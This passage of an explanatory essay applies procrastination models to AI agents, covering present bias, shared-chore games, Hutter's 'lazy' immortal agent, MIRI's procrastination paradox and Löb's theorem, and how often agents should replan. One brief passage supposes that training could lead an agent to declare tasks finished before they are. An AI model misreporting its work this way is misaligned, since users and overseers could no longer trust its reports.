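These guarantees depend on the agent knowing how biased it is. Kleinberg and colleagues consider agents that recognize their bias but misjudge its size. Misjudging it has a large effect on the migration. In each case below, the agent has a true β of 0.8 and must start by session 20.

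| Value the agent expects β to have later | Session in which it starts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 20 | 29 |
| 0.85 (too optimistic) | 20 | 29 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 2 | 11 |
| 0.7 (too pessimistic) | 1 | 10 |

The optimistic agent predicts that it would start in any even-numbered session, so it always expects to start within two sessions and is always willing to wait that long. Being mostly right about its own bias therefore doesn't help it. In general, an optimist's cost can be exponentially higher than the lowest possible cost, just like a naive agent's, while a pessimist's cost is at most the lowest possible cost divided by the β it expects. A designer who has to guess an agent's bias would do better to overestimate it.

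Sophistication has drawbacks too. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a task that a sophisticated agent completes for a reward of 9 or 11 but refuses for a reward of 10. At 9, the agent knows that it would abandon a tempting but laborious route, so it takes an easier one. At 10, it knows that it would follow the laborious route to the end, and the reward doesn't justify the effort. A reward of 11 is enough to justify that effort.

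Foresight does even more harm when the agent collects rewards instead of paying costs. O'Donoghue and Rabin change their film example by giving the person a coupon for one of the four films, which are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. A naive person plans to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday. A sophisticated person knows that she would give in on the third Saturday, which gives her reason to use the coupon on the second. She foresees this too, so she uses it on the first. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in such tasks a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share of the possible reward, whereas a naive one always collects at least a fraction β of it.

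### A bias that varies

With a fixed β, a naive agent facing the original migration either starts at once or never starts. Gravin and colleagues thought this was too extreme to describe people, so they let the bias vary randomly from step to step. The agent is still naive, but in some steps it has little or no bias.

Suppose the migrating agent has no bias in one session out of three and a strong bias in the others. It starts in the first unbiased session, after two delays on average, so the expected total is 12 hours. When the task stays the same size, an occasional unbiased session is enough to prevent a long delay.

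Occasional days without present bias don't keep the average effort low when the task grows quickly. In an example from Gravin and colleagues, a student's homework takes twice as much effort each day because she is forgetting the lecture. Each day there is a one-in-three chance that she has no bias and does the work. Otherwise she weighs present effort three times as heavily as future effort, and waits. She usually finishes within a few days, but the rare long delays take so much effort that they dominate the average. With twenty days available, the expected effort is about 470 times what the homework would have taken on the first day.

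Gravin and colleagues work out which distributions of bias can lead to very high costs. On each day, the agent inflates present costs by a factor b = 1/β, which can vary from day to day. Let z be the largest value, over all x, of x times the probability that b exceeds x on a given day. If z is below 1, the agent's expected cost is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost, however long the task. If z is exactly 1, the multiple grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and if z is above 1, it can grow exponentially. For example, z is 1 when b is spread evenly between 1 and 2, but 1.125 when b is spread evenly between 1 and 3, which is enough for exponential growth.

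A varying bias seems more natural for a language model than a fixed one, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random and may act differently in the same situation. If a coding agent had a one-in-ten chance of starting the migration in each session, it would delay nine times on average. But if the migration also grew by 20% per session, the expected amount of work would keep rising with the number of sessions available, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1.

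### What could act as β in a trained agent

The theorems above apply to any agent that follows the β rule, whether human or artificial. It is only a conjecture that trained language-model agents follow it, because the rule was built to explain human behaviour and none of these papers measures β in a language model. Several features of training could plausibly have a similar effect.

A penalty for each step of work, which a developer might add to discourage waste, could create a present bias if training scores each session separately. Work left for a later session would then add nothing to the agent's penalty, as if β were zero, and any workaround shorter than the migration would improve its score. The penalty would not create this bias by itself. If it counts every hour equally across sessions, the total is 10 for migrating at once and 11 for migrating after one delay, so training would favour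 starting early.

An agent trained this way may not intend to migrate, in which case it is short-sighted and not procrastinating. It might still write "migrate next session" in its notes, because the user asked for a migration or because people often write such plans. Its training would have given it no reason to carry out the plan, but from the outside its behavior would look much like naive present bias.

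Scoring by the next visible result could also lead to delay. A workaround produces a working feature within an hour, while the first nine hours of a migration may produce nothing that a test can detect. Shortening the migration to four hours would distinguish this explanation from present bias. With β at 0.8, the threshold would fall to 0.8 hours, so the agent would start at once, even if its progress remained invisible. An agent that pursues the next visible result would still prefer the one-hour workaround.

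If training rewards an agent as soon as it declares a task finished, the film coupon is a better comparison than the report. The bias would then make the agent act too soon, and it could declare tasks finished before they are.

An agent could also behave as if β were 0.8 because it underestimates future work by a fifth. The available evidence gives this idea little support, since the coding agents that predicted their own running times mostly overestimated them, which would make a postponed job look larger.

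A record of repeated delays is not enough to distinguish these explanations, or even to measure β, since every value below 0.9 produces the same record in the migration. Kleinberg and Oren prove that this limitation is general. In a graph with n nodes, the number of different paths produced by all possible values of β grows no faster than n².

A researcher could learn more by varying the length of the workaround and the size of the job. An agent with β at 0.8 should stop delaying a ten-hour migration when the workaround reaches two hours, and a twenty-hour migration when it reaches four. If the workaround length at which the agent stops delaying does not rise in proportion to the size of the job, a single β does not describe the agent.

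O'Donoghue and Rabin's work suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's plans. The agent must do a task on one of three dates, and the effort is immediate while the reward comes later. On the first date, the task takes no effort and earns 1; on the second, it takes an effort of 5 and earns 8; on the third, it takes an effort of 1 and earns nothing. A naive agent with β = 1/2 passes up the first date because it expects to do the task on the second. On the second date, the effort of 5 outweighs the reward, which the agent discounts to 4, so it waits again and does the task on the third date for no reward.

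No time-consistent agent would choose the third date, since the first is better in every respect. A language model might still occasionally choose it by mistake, so the researcher would need to repeat the test many times and check that the agent chooses the third date less often when the second is unavailable.

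## Agents with consistent preferences that still defer

An agent can leave a database migration undone even if it has no present bias and its preferences never change. It might expect another agent to do the work, or it might have no deadline.

### A shared chore with a deadline

In the labour games of Schiavone and colleagues, a group of agents must do U units of work within T steps. At each step, every agent either does one unit, which lowers its own utility, or idles. If the group does fewer than U units in that time, every agent receives a penalty. The agents can see who is working but cannot otherwise communicate.

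An agent's labour capacity is the largest number of units of work it would do to avoid failure, which equals its failure penalty divided by its cost per unit. Suppose a job takes 10 units, the group has 14 steps, and an agent has a failure penalty of 60 and a cost per unit of 5. The agent's capacity is 12, so it would do the whole job alone, at a cost of 50, rather than lose 60.

A unit of work takes the same effort at any step, so an agent that knew it was alone would have no reason to prefer early or late steps. But if others might help, waiting can only save it work, as long as enough steps remain. The agent therefore idles for four steps and works in each of the last ten. If another agent does a unit while the first is idling, the first idles for one more step. Schiavone and colleagues prove that an agent willing to do the whole job delays in this way and that the job ends at the last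 step.

Two such agents would both start working at step 5, and each would see that the other was committed to finishing. Eight units would remain, which the two can do in four steps, so they would idle from step 6 to step 10 and work through the last four steps. Each would do five units and the job would be done on time, but it would fail if either agent missed a unit in those last four steps.

The theory predicts that groups of less willing agents never start. Suppose each of two agents would lose only 30 if the job failed, which makes their capacity 6. Neither would do 10 units alone, but both would gain by doing five each, at a cost of 25. Schiavone and colleagues conclude that neither will begin, because in their model an agent counts on help only from agents that are already working, and one that went first might waste its effort. Only agents that would do the whole job alone therefore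 contribute.

This conclusion depends on the agents expecting little help. If each expected the other to work in all of the last five steps, both would do so, because idling even once would bring the penalty of 30. Schiavone and colleagues propose a similar remedy, "optimistic" agents that assume enough others will join in to do the job.

They also trained four agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Each job took 10 to 12 units of work. Two agents had a capacity of 12, and the others had capacities of 6 and 2. The training gave later penalties their full weight, so the agents had no reason to discount them, but they still learned to finish at the last step. The two agents with high capacity did about half the work each, and the other two averaged less than one unit per game. The groups almost always finished, but every group contained two agents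 willing to do the job alone, so the experiment did not test the prediction about less willing groups.

Schiavone and colleagues cut the cost of each agent's first unit by 90% to make the agents act optimistically. The two low-capacity agents then each did about one unit per game. The agents also did more work when they were shown one another's costs, but the groups failed more often. The researchers suspect that this turned the job into a game of chicken, in which each agent waits for another to give way. In both versions, the agents still tended to finish at the last step.

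### A student who plans to work late

A lone agent can also leave most of its work until just before a deadline without departing from its plan. *Read This Paper Later* (Fischer, 1999) models a student with a term paper due. She prefers to have leisure sooner, but she discounts future leisure geometrically, so her preferences are time-consistent.

Fischer treats the student's leisure before the deadline as a limited stock that she uses up. Under the best plan, an extra hour of leisure has the same discounted value on every day she works. If a 1% increase in her daily leisure is always worth the same to her, however much she already has, then her leisure shrinks by a fixed percentage each day. For example, if she discounts by 5% a day and has two weeks for a paper that takes about 90 hours, she does no work on the first day, just over an hour on the second and nearly 12 hours on the last.

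Fischer doubts that impatience alone explains serious procrastination in people. A student with consistent preferences would need an annual discount rate of nearly 3,800% for her leisure to shrink by even 1% a day. The model also can't explain why people regard their own procrastination as a problem, since this student does exactly what she wants.

A teacher can make a student with consistent preferences start a paper sooner by setting an earlier deadline for part of it. The earlier deadline makes her worse off by her own measure, unless she would have met it anyway, in which case it has no effect. The present-biased student on the three-week course, by contrast, finished only because of such a deadline.

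Putting off work is also risky when its length is uncertain. In another version of the model, the student learns how long the writing will take only after she finishes the reading. A more impatient student takes longer to finish the reading, so she is more likely to run out of time if the writing turns out to be long. This happens even if she estimates the work as accurately as anyone else.

### A lifetime without end

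Schiavone and colleagues point out that without a hard deadline, their agents would never do the work, because waiting one more step would never cause failure. A lone agent can go wrong for a related reason. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes theoretical agents with unlimited computing power that maximize their total lifetime reward. In one of his examples, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday. Each holiday day earns a reward of 1, and each workday earns nothing.

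The longer the agent works without a break, the more holiday it gets for each day of work. It therefore does best to work for s days first and then take s² days of holiday, where s + s² equals its lifetime in days.

| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that alternated two days of work with four days of holiday would earn only about 73 in a lifetime of 110 days.

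If the agent lives forever, its total reward can be infinite, so it cannot simply choose the plan with the highest total. It could instead choose each day's action by what is best for every sufficiently long lifetime. On day 1,000, for example, every agent with a lifetime of at least 1,001,000 days should be working. The same is true of any other day if the lifetime is long enough, so the immortal agent works every day and earns nothing. Hutter describes this case under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy".

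In this example, a longer finite life is always better. The agent spends 91% of a 110-day life on holiday and 99% of a 10,100-day life. The share approaches 100% as the life gets longer, but is zero if the life never ends.

Hutter also considers an agent that maximizes its average reward per day. This does not help, because no finite number of days can change the average over an endless life. An agent could idle for a thousand years, then follow the best plan, and have the same average as one that started at once. Delaying the migration by any finite time would therefore not lower the agent's average.

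Hutter was unsure how much the choice of lifetime matters in practice. He thought any very large number might do, but also that the choice might turn out to be a central problem for planning in AI. The example is unusual because the reward on one day can depend on an arbitrarily long stretch of earlier days. Hutter conjectured that an endless lifetime does no harm in environments without such long-range effects.

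### A button that gains value

Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns a reward of t. Whatever step the agent chooses, the next one would earn more, so there is no best plan. Never pressing earns nothing, which is worse than every other plan.

The agent's preferences have no cycles and never change. It always prefers pressing later to pressing earlier, and pressing at any step to never pressing. But if it compares what it would get by pressing now with what it could still get by waiting, it will wait at every step. By contrast, Lattimore and Hutter's agent that never stops has a best plan at every step but keeps replacing it because its horizon moves.

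The problem also arises when the reward is bounded. If pressing the button at step t gave a reward of t/(t + 1), as in Lattimore and Hutter's example, waiting would still always be better. But the agent could settle for a reward close to the limit of 1, since pressing at step 999 gives 0.999. With a reward of t, there is no such limit to get close to, and whenever the agent presses, it could have gained arbitrarily more by waiting longer.

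Discounting sometimes ensures that a best plan exists. If the agent multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, pressing is most valuable at steps 9 and 10. But if the reward doubled at every step, its discounted value would still grow by 80% per step, and the agent would wait forever.

The agent could also leave the decision to chance by tossing a fair coin at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and pressing the button the first time the coin lands heads. It will almost certainly press eventually, and has a seven in eight chance of doing so by step 8. Its expected reward is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 and so on. Each term equals 1, so the sum grows without limit. The agent could still do better by making its first toss at step 4, which would double every possible reward.

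A sensible agent must therefore accept a plan that it knows it could improve, as Tenenbaum and Raffman allow the self-torturer to do.

### The procrastination paradox

In the procrastination paradox, an agent waits forever even though waiting has no advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in a short report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the report among the results of a workshop that December.

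Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain the paradox in more detail. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It treats its later self as a separate successor whose behaviour it has to reason about. It presses the button unless it can prove that someone will press it later.

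The agent reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. My successor will follow the same rule. It will therefore either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later.
3. If my successor presses the button, my goal is achieved.
4. If my successor has a proof, I trust the proof, so someone will press the button later.
5. Someone will therefore press the button in either case, and I have now proved it. My rule allows me to wait.

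Every successor is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so no agent presses the button. The rule permits waiting but doesn't require it, though if pressing took even a little effort, the agent would have a reason to wait.

The mistake is in step 4. Each agent's proof relies on the next agent's proof, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses the button.

The agent can't avoid trusting its successor by calculating exactly what the successor will do, because it would also have to calculate what the successor predicts about its own successor, and so on without end. MIRI's *New report*, which announces later work by Fallenstein and Soares, gives another reason, which applies to self-improving agents. If an agent could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor.

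### Why self-trust is difficult

A proof system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It "trusts itself" about a statement P if it can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true". The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system can trust itself about P only if it can already prove P, a limit also noted in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If this system proves L, then P is true."

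1. Suppose the system proves L. It can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. From these two facts it can derive P.
2. The system can follow this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if this system proves L, then it proves P".
3. The system trusts itself about P, so it can go one step further and prove "if this system proves L, then P is true".
4. That statement is L, so the system has now proved L.
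5. By step 1, it can also prove P.

The argument works whether or not P is true. A system that proves "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" also proves P, even if P is "0 = 1". The same holds if P is "someone will press the button", whatever the agents actually do.

Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. Suppose two programs play a game in which each does better by cheating the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. If each program cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem lets them prove that they will both cooperate, so they do. By contrast, an agent that proves someone will press the button does not press it itself.

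The problem extends beyond agents that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), an attempt to deal with it in models of knowledge and belief, shows that several standard logics become contradictory when agents can form sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to avoid the difficulty by giving each successor a slightly different proof system. Each system in their endless chain trusts the next one but not itself. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that these systems are consistent but unsound.

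A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of ordinary arithmetic with an added axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, this axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

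Consistency does not guarantee that the button will be pressed. Suppose a system proves that someone will press it eventually. That claim could still be true after a million steps without a press, or after any other finite number, so the system can remain consistent even if nobody ever presses the button.

An agent that uses standard set theory does press the button. It cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, so step 4 of its reasoning fails and under its rule it must press. But for the same reason, it cannot approve obviously safe changes to its own program, or even leaving its program unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution must allow agents to trust their successors without letting them put off pressing the button forever.

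### The paradox without proofs

Jessica Taylor constructed a version that uses probabilities instead of proofs. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

Let B₁ be the probability that the first agent or any later one presses the button, B₂ the probability that the second agent or any later one does, and so on. Each agent asks the oracle about the agents after it. If the probability that one of them will press is below 1, the agent must press the button itself. Otherwise it may press or not.

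If B₁ were below 1, B₂ would be too, because a press by the second agent or a later one counts towards both. The first agent would therefore have to press, making B₁ equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so B₁ must be 1, and the same argument applies to B₂ and all the others.

The oracle must therefore report that someone is certain to press the button. But nothing prevents it from also reporting that each particular agent has no chance of pressing. Then B₁ equals 1 because B₂ does, B₂ equals 1 because B₃ does, and so on, without any agent ever pressing. Standard probability theory rules out these answers, because if each agent in the sequence has zero probability of pressing, the probability that any of them presses is also zero, but the oracle's answers only have to be consistent from one agent to the next.

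The oracle could also report, without contradiction, that every agent presses. Taylor's version therefore shows that agents may never press, even though each acts sensibly on the oracle's report.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that estimates quantities from arguments, without requiring proofs, might be able to trust itself because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. Getting around Löb's theorem would not be enough to avoid the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed to do so had almost the same problem with the button.

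### Proposed repairs

One fix is to make the chain of successors finite. Fallenstein and Soares number the proof systems so that system 0 is standard set theory and each higher system assumes that the one just below it is sound. An agent that starts with system 7 can leave the button to a successor with system 6, which can leave it to one with system 5, and so on. The agent with system 0 cannot trust any successor, so it presses the button itself, and every earlier agent was right to expect that the button would be pressed.

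However, the agent can change its program only seven times. A larger starting number would still limit both later changes and how long the agent could put off pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory for an agent that should be able to keep improving itself.

Fallenstein therefore constructed an endless chain of systems that are all sound, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. System n consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that system n + 1 is consistent unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each system can prove by calculation that its own number does not encode such a proof, and therefore that the next system is consistent. But it cannot prove that no number encodes such a proof. If it could, Löb's problem would return.

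In this chain, agents can trust their successors about claims that something holds at every moment, such as "the AI never destroys the world". If such a claim is false, it fails at some particular moment. A system can check that moment by calculation, so a consistent system cannot prove the false claim. But the claim that someone will eventually press the button can be false without failing at any particular moment, and the chain does not generally let an agent trust a successor about claims like this.

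With a deadline, a finite check can settle whether the goal is met. For example, whether someone presses the button by step 100 is clear by step 100. An agent that trusts its successor only to be consistent can therefore trust the successor's proof that someone will press the button in time.

Another repair is discounting, which gives actions less value the later they happen. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and loses a tenth of its value with each step, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses at once. Discounting also rules out the endless chain of expectations in Taylor's version. If the first agent values the situation at 0.5 and doesn't press, the second must value it at 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If nobody presses, the required value keeps rising and passes 1 at the eighth agent, which is impossible because the button is never worth more than 1.

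Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting also works with the endless chain of sound systems. Rewards after a distant date can add only a little to the total, so an agent can compare two plans by checking finite stretches of time. Successors can trust a comparison of this form.

But discounting changes the goal. If value falls by a tenth at each step, keeping a species alive for 50 steps is worth more than 99% as much as keeping it alive forever, which many people would reject. Discounting can also cause delay when the action itself takes effort, as with the agent that discounted the migration's hours geometrically at γ = 0.85 and never began it.

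Weaver proposes a weaker kind of trust. When an agent learns that its successor has proved a statement, it may conclude that the statement is "assertible", which does not guarantee that the statement is true. It is unclear whether this would help with the button, because the agent wants someone to actually press it.

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares considered the problem still open. Researchers have since studied which properties of an agent persist when it changes itself or creates successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketches results for agents that choose actions by expected value, without needing a proof for each action.

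### A finite number of handovers

A common objection to the paradox is that real agents never face an infinite series of choices, because their computing time is limited and their projects end. Many ways of reasoning fail in infinite cases, so one more failure might not matter. Defenders of this research reply that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, and that a theory of reliable reasoning should explain how they see this.

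The objection is partly right. Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly 20 sessions and that the agent in each one can press the button. The agent in session 20 has no successor, so it presses. The agent in session 19 can predict this and wait, and so can every agent before it. They are right to trust the last agent, and Taylor's endless chain of expectations cannot arise. But nobody presses the button until the last session, just as the work is left until the end in a labour game, and if anything goes wrong in that session, the button is never pressed.

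For the migration, such an argument shows only that the work will get done, not that waiting is a good idea. An agent that minimizes total hours would start immediately, however much it trusted its successors. An agent that cared only about finishing the migration by the end would be willing to wait until session 20 and waste 19 hours.

The danger is greater when the agents do not know which session will be the last. Suppose there is a 5% chance after each session that the user ends the project. The migration then has at most a 95% chance of getting done if it is left to the next session, and at most a 36% chance if it is left for twenty sessions. An agent that calculated this would start immediately, because the risk reduces the value of waiting just as a discount would. But if every agent assumes that the next one will do the migration, it never gets done, and the last agent cannot know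 that its assumption is false.

Language-model agents don't normally search for proofs before they act, so Löb's theorem does not directly limit them. The informal argument could still mislead them. An agent might leave the migration for the next session because it expects a competent successor with the same goal. But if the successor is the same model with the same instructions and information, it will probably make the same choice, so the agent's own decision to postpone is evidence that its successor will postpone too.

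Trusting the next session is more reasonable when it will differ in a relevant way. The user may have supplied a missing password by then, or the deadline may be too close to allow another delay. A handover file that counts the postponements and allows at most seven would have a similar effect to the chain of proof systems that ends at 0.

None of this shows that language-model agents defer because they trust their successors. The agents that Schiavone and colleagues trained were small programs playing a simple game, and the work on the button is theoretical. A researcher could test the idea by giving the same agent the same migration in separate runs, telling it that another session will follow, that a different model will run that session, or that no further session is certain. If trust in a successor causes the delay, the agent should start sooner when it has less reason to expect a successor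 to do the work.

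## When an agent should reconsider its plan

An agent can keep deferring a database migration by replanning in every session and putting a smaller job first each time, even if it doesn't expect a successor to do the work. An agent that never revised its plans would avoid this, but it would also continue the migration after the user had cancelled it. An agent therefore needs a rule for when to reopen a decision.

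### Intentions that settle a question

In Bratman's view, an intention settles what to do, which a desire alone does not. A coding agent that merely wants to migrate still has to weigh that desire against other considerations. Once it intends to migrate in the third session, it can move on to further questions, such as which tables to move first, and the user can arrange other work around that session. These benefits would disappear if the agent reconsidered the decision at every step, so it should not reopen the decision unless something goes wrong.

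According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's account has two main requirements. A person should generally keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. They should also take seriously how they will see the decision when the plan is complete, or at suitable stages if the plan has no end. A change of plan that a person will later regret is usually a mistake, though Bratman allows that regret can be misguided.

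The pressure to keep to a plan would save Abraham from his loss. Once he has decided to obey God, he should not turn back at the foot of the mountain merely because turning back is also permissible. Similarly, a coding agent that cannot rank a fast new database against a reliable old one would need a new reason to stop the migration halfway. Broome worried that a person could then justify any act by deciding to do it. Bratman's condition answers part of this worry, since a plan to do something unjustified is flawed from the start.

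The requirement about regret deals with temptation. Suppose a woman plans to save for retirement, but each time she could save, she prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. If she changes her plan each time, she will reach old age without savings and regret it. She should therefore keep to her plan, much as Quinn's self-torturer should keep to his stopping point. In more recent work, Bratman has moved away from the idea that she must act against her current preferences, and suggests instead that there may be rational pressure on her to change them.

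### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently starting afresh. If the hyperbolic discounter that kept rescheduling the migration were resolute, it would start in the third session, as it first planned, and spend 12 hours in total. Unlike a sophisticated agent, it could also adopt plans that it predicts it will not want to follow.

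Resolute choice conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open to an agent should affect its choice. The main objection to resolute choice is similar, namely that an agent seems to have no reason to follow a plan it would not choose now.

The objection is strongest in a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon, drinking would only make you ill. If you foresee this, you will expect not to drink, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention at midnight.

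McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that you should form the intention and then drink, since someone who always picks the best available act never gets the million. They hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns, even when this leads her to an act that does not serve them best.

Critics can accept that a person benefits from being disposed to drink the toxin and still deny that drinking it is rational. In an example from Derek Parfit, a man whose house is being robbed takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that the robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, but that does not make his raving sensible. Resolute choice implies that one should drink the toxin, and many philosophers find this so implausible that they count it against the theory.

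A defender of plans does not have to accept it. Bratman's condition about regret seems to separate the two cases, because the woman without savings would have something to regret, while someone who kept the million and did not drink the toxin would not. The migration also differs from the toxin case because the user gets a new database only if the agent carries out the plan, and at every session the agent would waste fewer hours by starting than by waiting again.

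Resoluteness does not improve a bad plan, however, such as the geometric discounter's plan never to migrate.

Another, more practical reply is that the objection holds only if the agent's present judgement is at least as good as the judgement behind the plan. If an agent that makes errors "would not now choose" a plan, it may have misjudged the plan.

### Two projects and a noisy estimate

Suppose the user wants two equally valuable projects, the database migration and a rewrite of the shop's payment system. Each takes ten one-hour sessions. If the agent leaves a project before finishing it, the rest of the code changes in the meantime and the agent has to start that project again. In every session, the agent re-estimates the hours left on both projects and works on the one with the lower estimate. Each estimate is independently five hours too high or five hours too low, with equal probability.

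After one session on the migration, nine hours of work remain, compared with ten for the payment system. One time in four, the agent overestimates the migration by five hours and underestimates the payment system by five, so it compares 14 hours with 5 and switches. The risk of switching stays the same as the work advances. Even with one hour left on the migration, the same errors produce estimates of 6 hours for the migration and 5 for the payment system.

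To finish, the agent has to make nine such decisions in a row without switching, which has a probability of (3/4)⁹, or about 7.5%. On average, it needs about 50 sessions to finish either project. Twenty sessions would be enough for both, but in 74% of cases the agent has finished neither by then.

This agent has no present bias or circular preferences, and its errors average out to zero. It always picks the project that seems closest to completion. A constant bias would do no harm, since an agent that tripled both estimates would still rank the projects correctly. The agent is delayed because its errors change with each new estimate and it loses work every time it switches projects. If unfinished work kept its value, the agent would complete one of the projects by session 19 regardless of its errors.

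Reconsidering less often almost solves the problem. An agent that makes new estimates only after every fifth session has one chance to switch during each project, and finishes its first project after about 12 sessions on average. If it instead reconsiders every session but switches only when the other project looks more than five hours shorter, the average is about 15 sessions. It could also average each new estimate with its earlier ones to reduce the effect of a single error.

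The disadvantage of reviewing the plan less often is that the agent reacts more slowly to real changes. If the user cancelled the migration just after a review, an agent that reviewed its plan only every fifth session could waste most of the next five sessions.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Computer scientists were studying this trade-off long before language-model agents existed. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes on a grid, in a world that changes unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and the world to compare ways of deciding when to think and when to act. The paper hypothesizes that the best strategy depends largely on the environment.

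*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. In a simplified Tileworld, the agent earned points by reaching holes, which appeared at random and vanished after a time. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and how much of its plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. A bold agent completed its whole plan first, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

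Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent much of their time checking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and took advantage of new ones nearby. The results also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes as long as one step. A bold agent, which plans once and then takes all ten steps, reaches the hole in 11 units of time. A cautious agent, which plans before every step, takes 20. If the world doesn't change, the bold agent collects almost twice as much. But if the hole vanishes after the second step, the bold agent wastes the other eight steps, while the cautious agent notices the next time it plans.

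In Tileworld, the holes keep appearing and vanishing while the agent plans. Most tests of language-model agents pause the world until the model has answered, so extra planning uses computing power but doesn't cause the agent to miss anything. If the time it takes were the only drawback of planning, a language model in such a test should do best by planning at every step.

### Planning every step or every few steps

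Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that it often does not. They define the benefit of a new plan as the reward the agent can expect from following it, minus the reward it can expect from keeping the old one. Against this they set the text that the model must generate, the time this takes, and the harm from unstable behaviour. They write this last cost as

k × f × (1 − Q),

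where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. If Q runs from 0 to 1, an agent that plans at every step with a quality of 0.9 pays 0.1k. An agent whose plans have a quality of only 0.6 pays the same if it plans every fourth step. Paglieri and colleagues use the formula to explain their results and do not calculate it for any agent.

Their main tests used the model Llama-3.3-70B without extra training. In Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. Over 100 games per setting, it did best when it planned every four steps:

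| When the agent plans | Reward | Tokens (small pieces of text) generated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The differences in reward are small, but planning at every step took more than three times as much text and lost most of the benefit.

A second task shows the cause more clearly. The agent has to find a target in a network of points but sees only the nearby ones. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often it returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. The agent that never planned also turned back a lot. Having a plan apparently made the agent turn back less, and constantly replacing the plan undid this effect, as in the example of the two projects.

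The set-up may have made this worse. When the agent writes a new plan, the software removes the old one from the context window, so an agent that has changed its plan five times sees only the latest one and has to infer the earlier ones from its recent actions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did best on the network task when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suspect the task was too easy for it to need plans. In Crafter, planning at every step clearly hurt Gemini, but some of the apparent instability was a formatting problem, because the model confused the marker for a plan with markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning.

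Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *PilotRL* with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained to write and follow plans. They tested it on BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms where the agent follows instructions to find and move objects.

| When the agent updates its plan | Task success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
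| Every 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

Lu and colleagues explain that frequent updates let the agent correct its errors before they build up. Another possible explanation is that the model was trained with a plan that changed after every step, so the slower schedules were unfamiliar to it. A fairer comparison would train a separate model for each schedule. The success figures may also include efficiency, because the main evaluation gives the same 68.2% for this model on BabyAI, and that score is an average of completion and efficiency. If so, longer routes would lower the score even when the agent completed the task.

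"New plan" also means different things in the two papers. In Lu and colleagues' system, an update keeps the steps already taken and revises the remaining ones. Training also rewarded the model for completing tasks without detours. Its updates are therefore closer to corrections than to fresh choices, and should cause less switching. Frequent updates are also more useful when a plan consists of exact moves, because one locked door can make them obsolete, while a general plan such as "find food first" stays valid longer.

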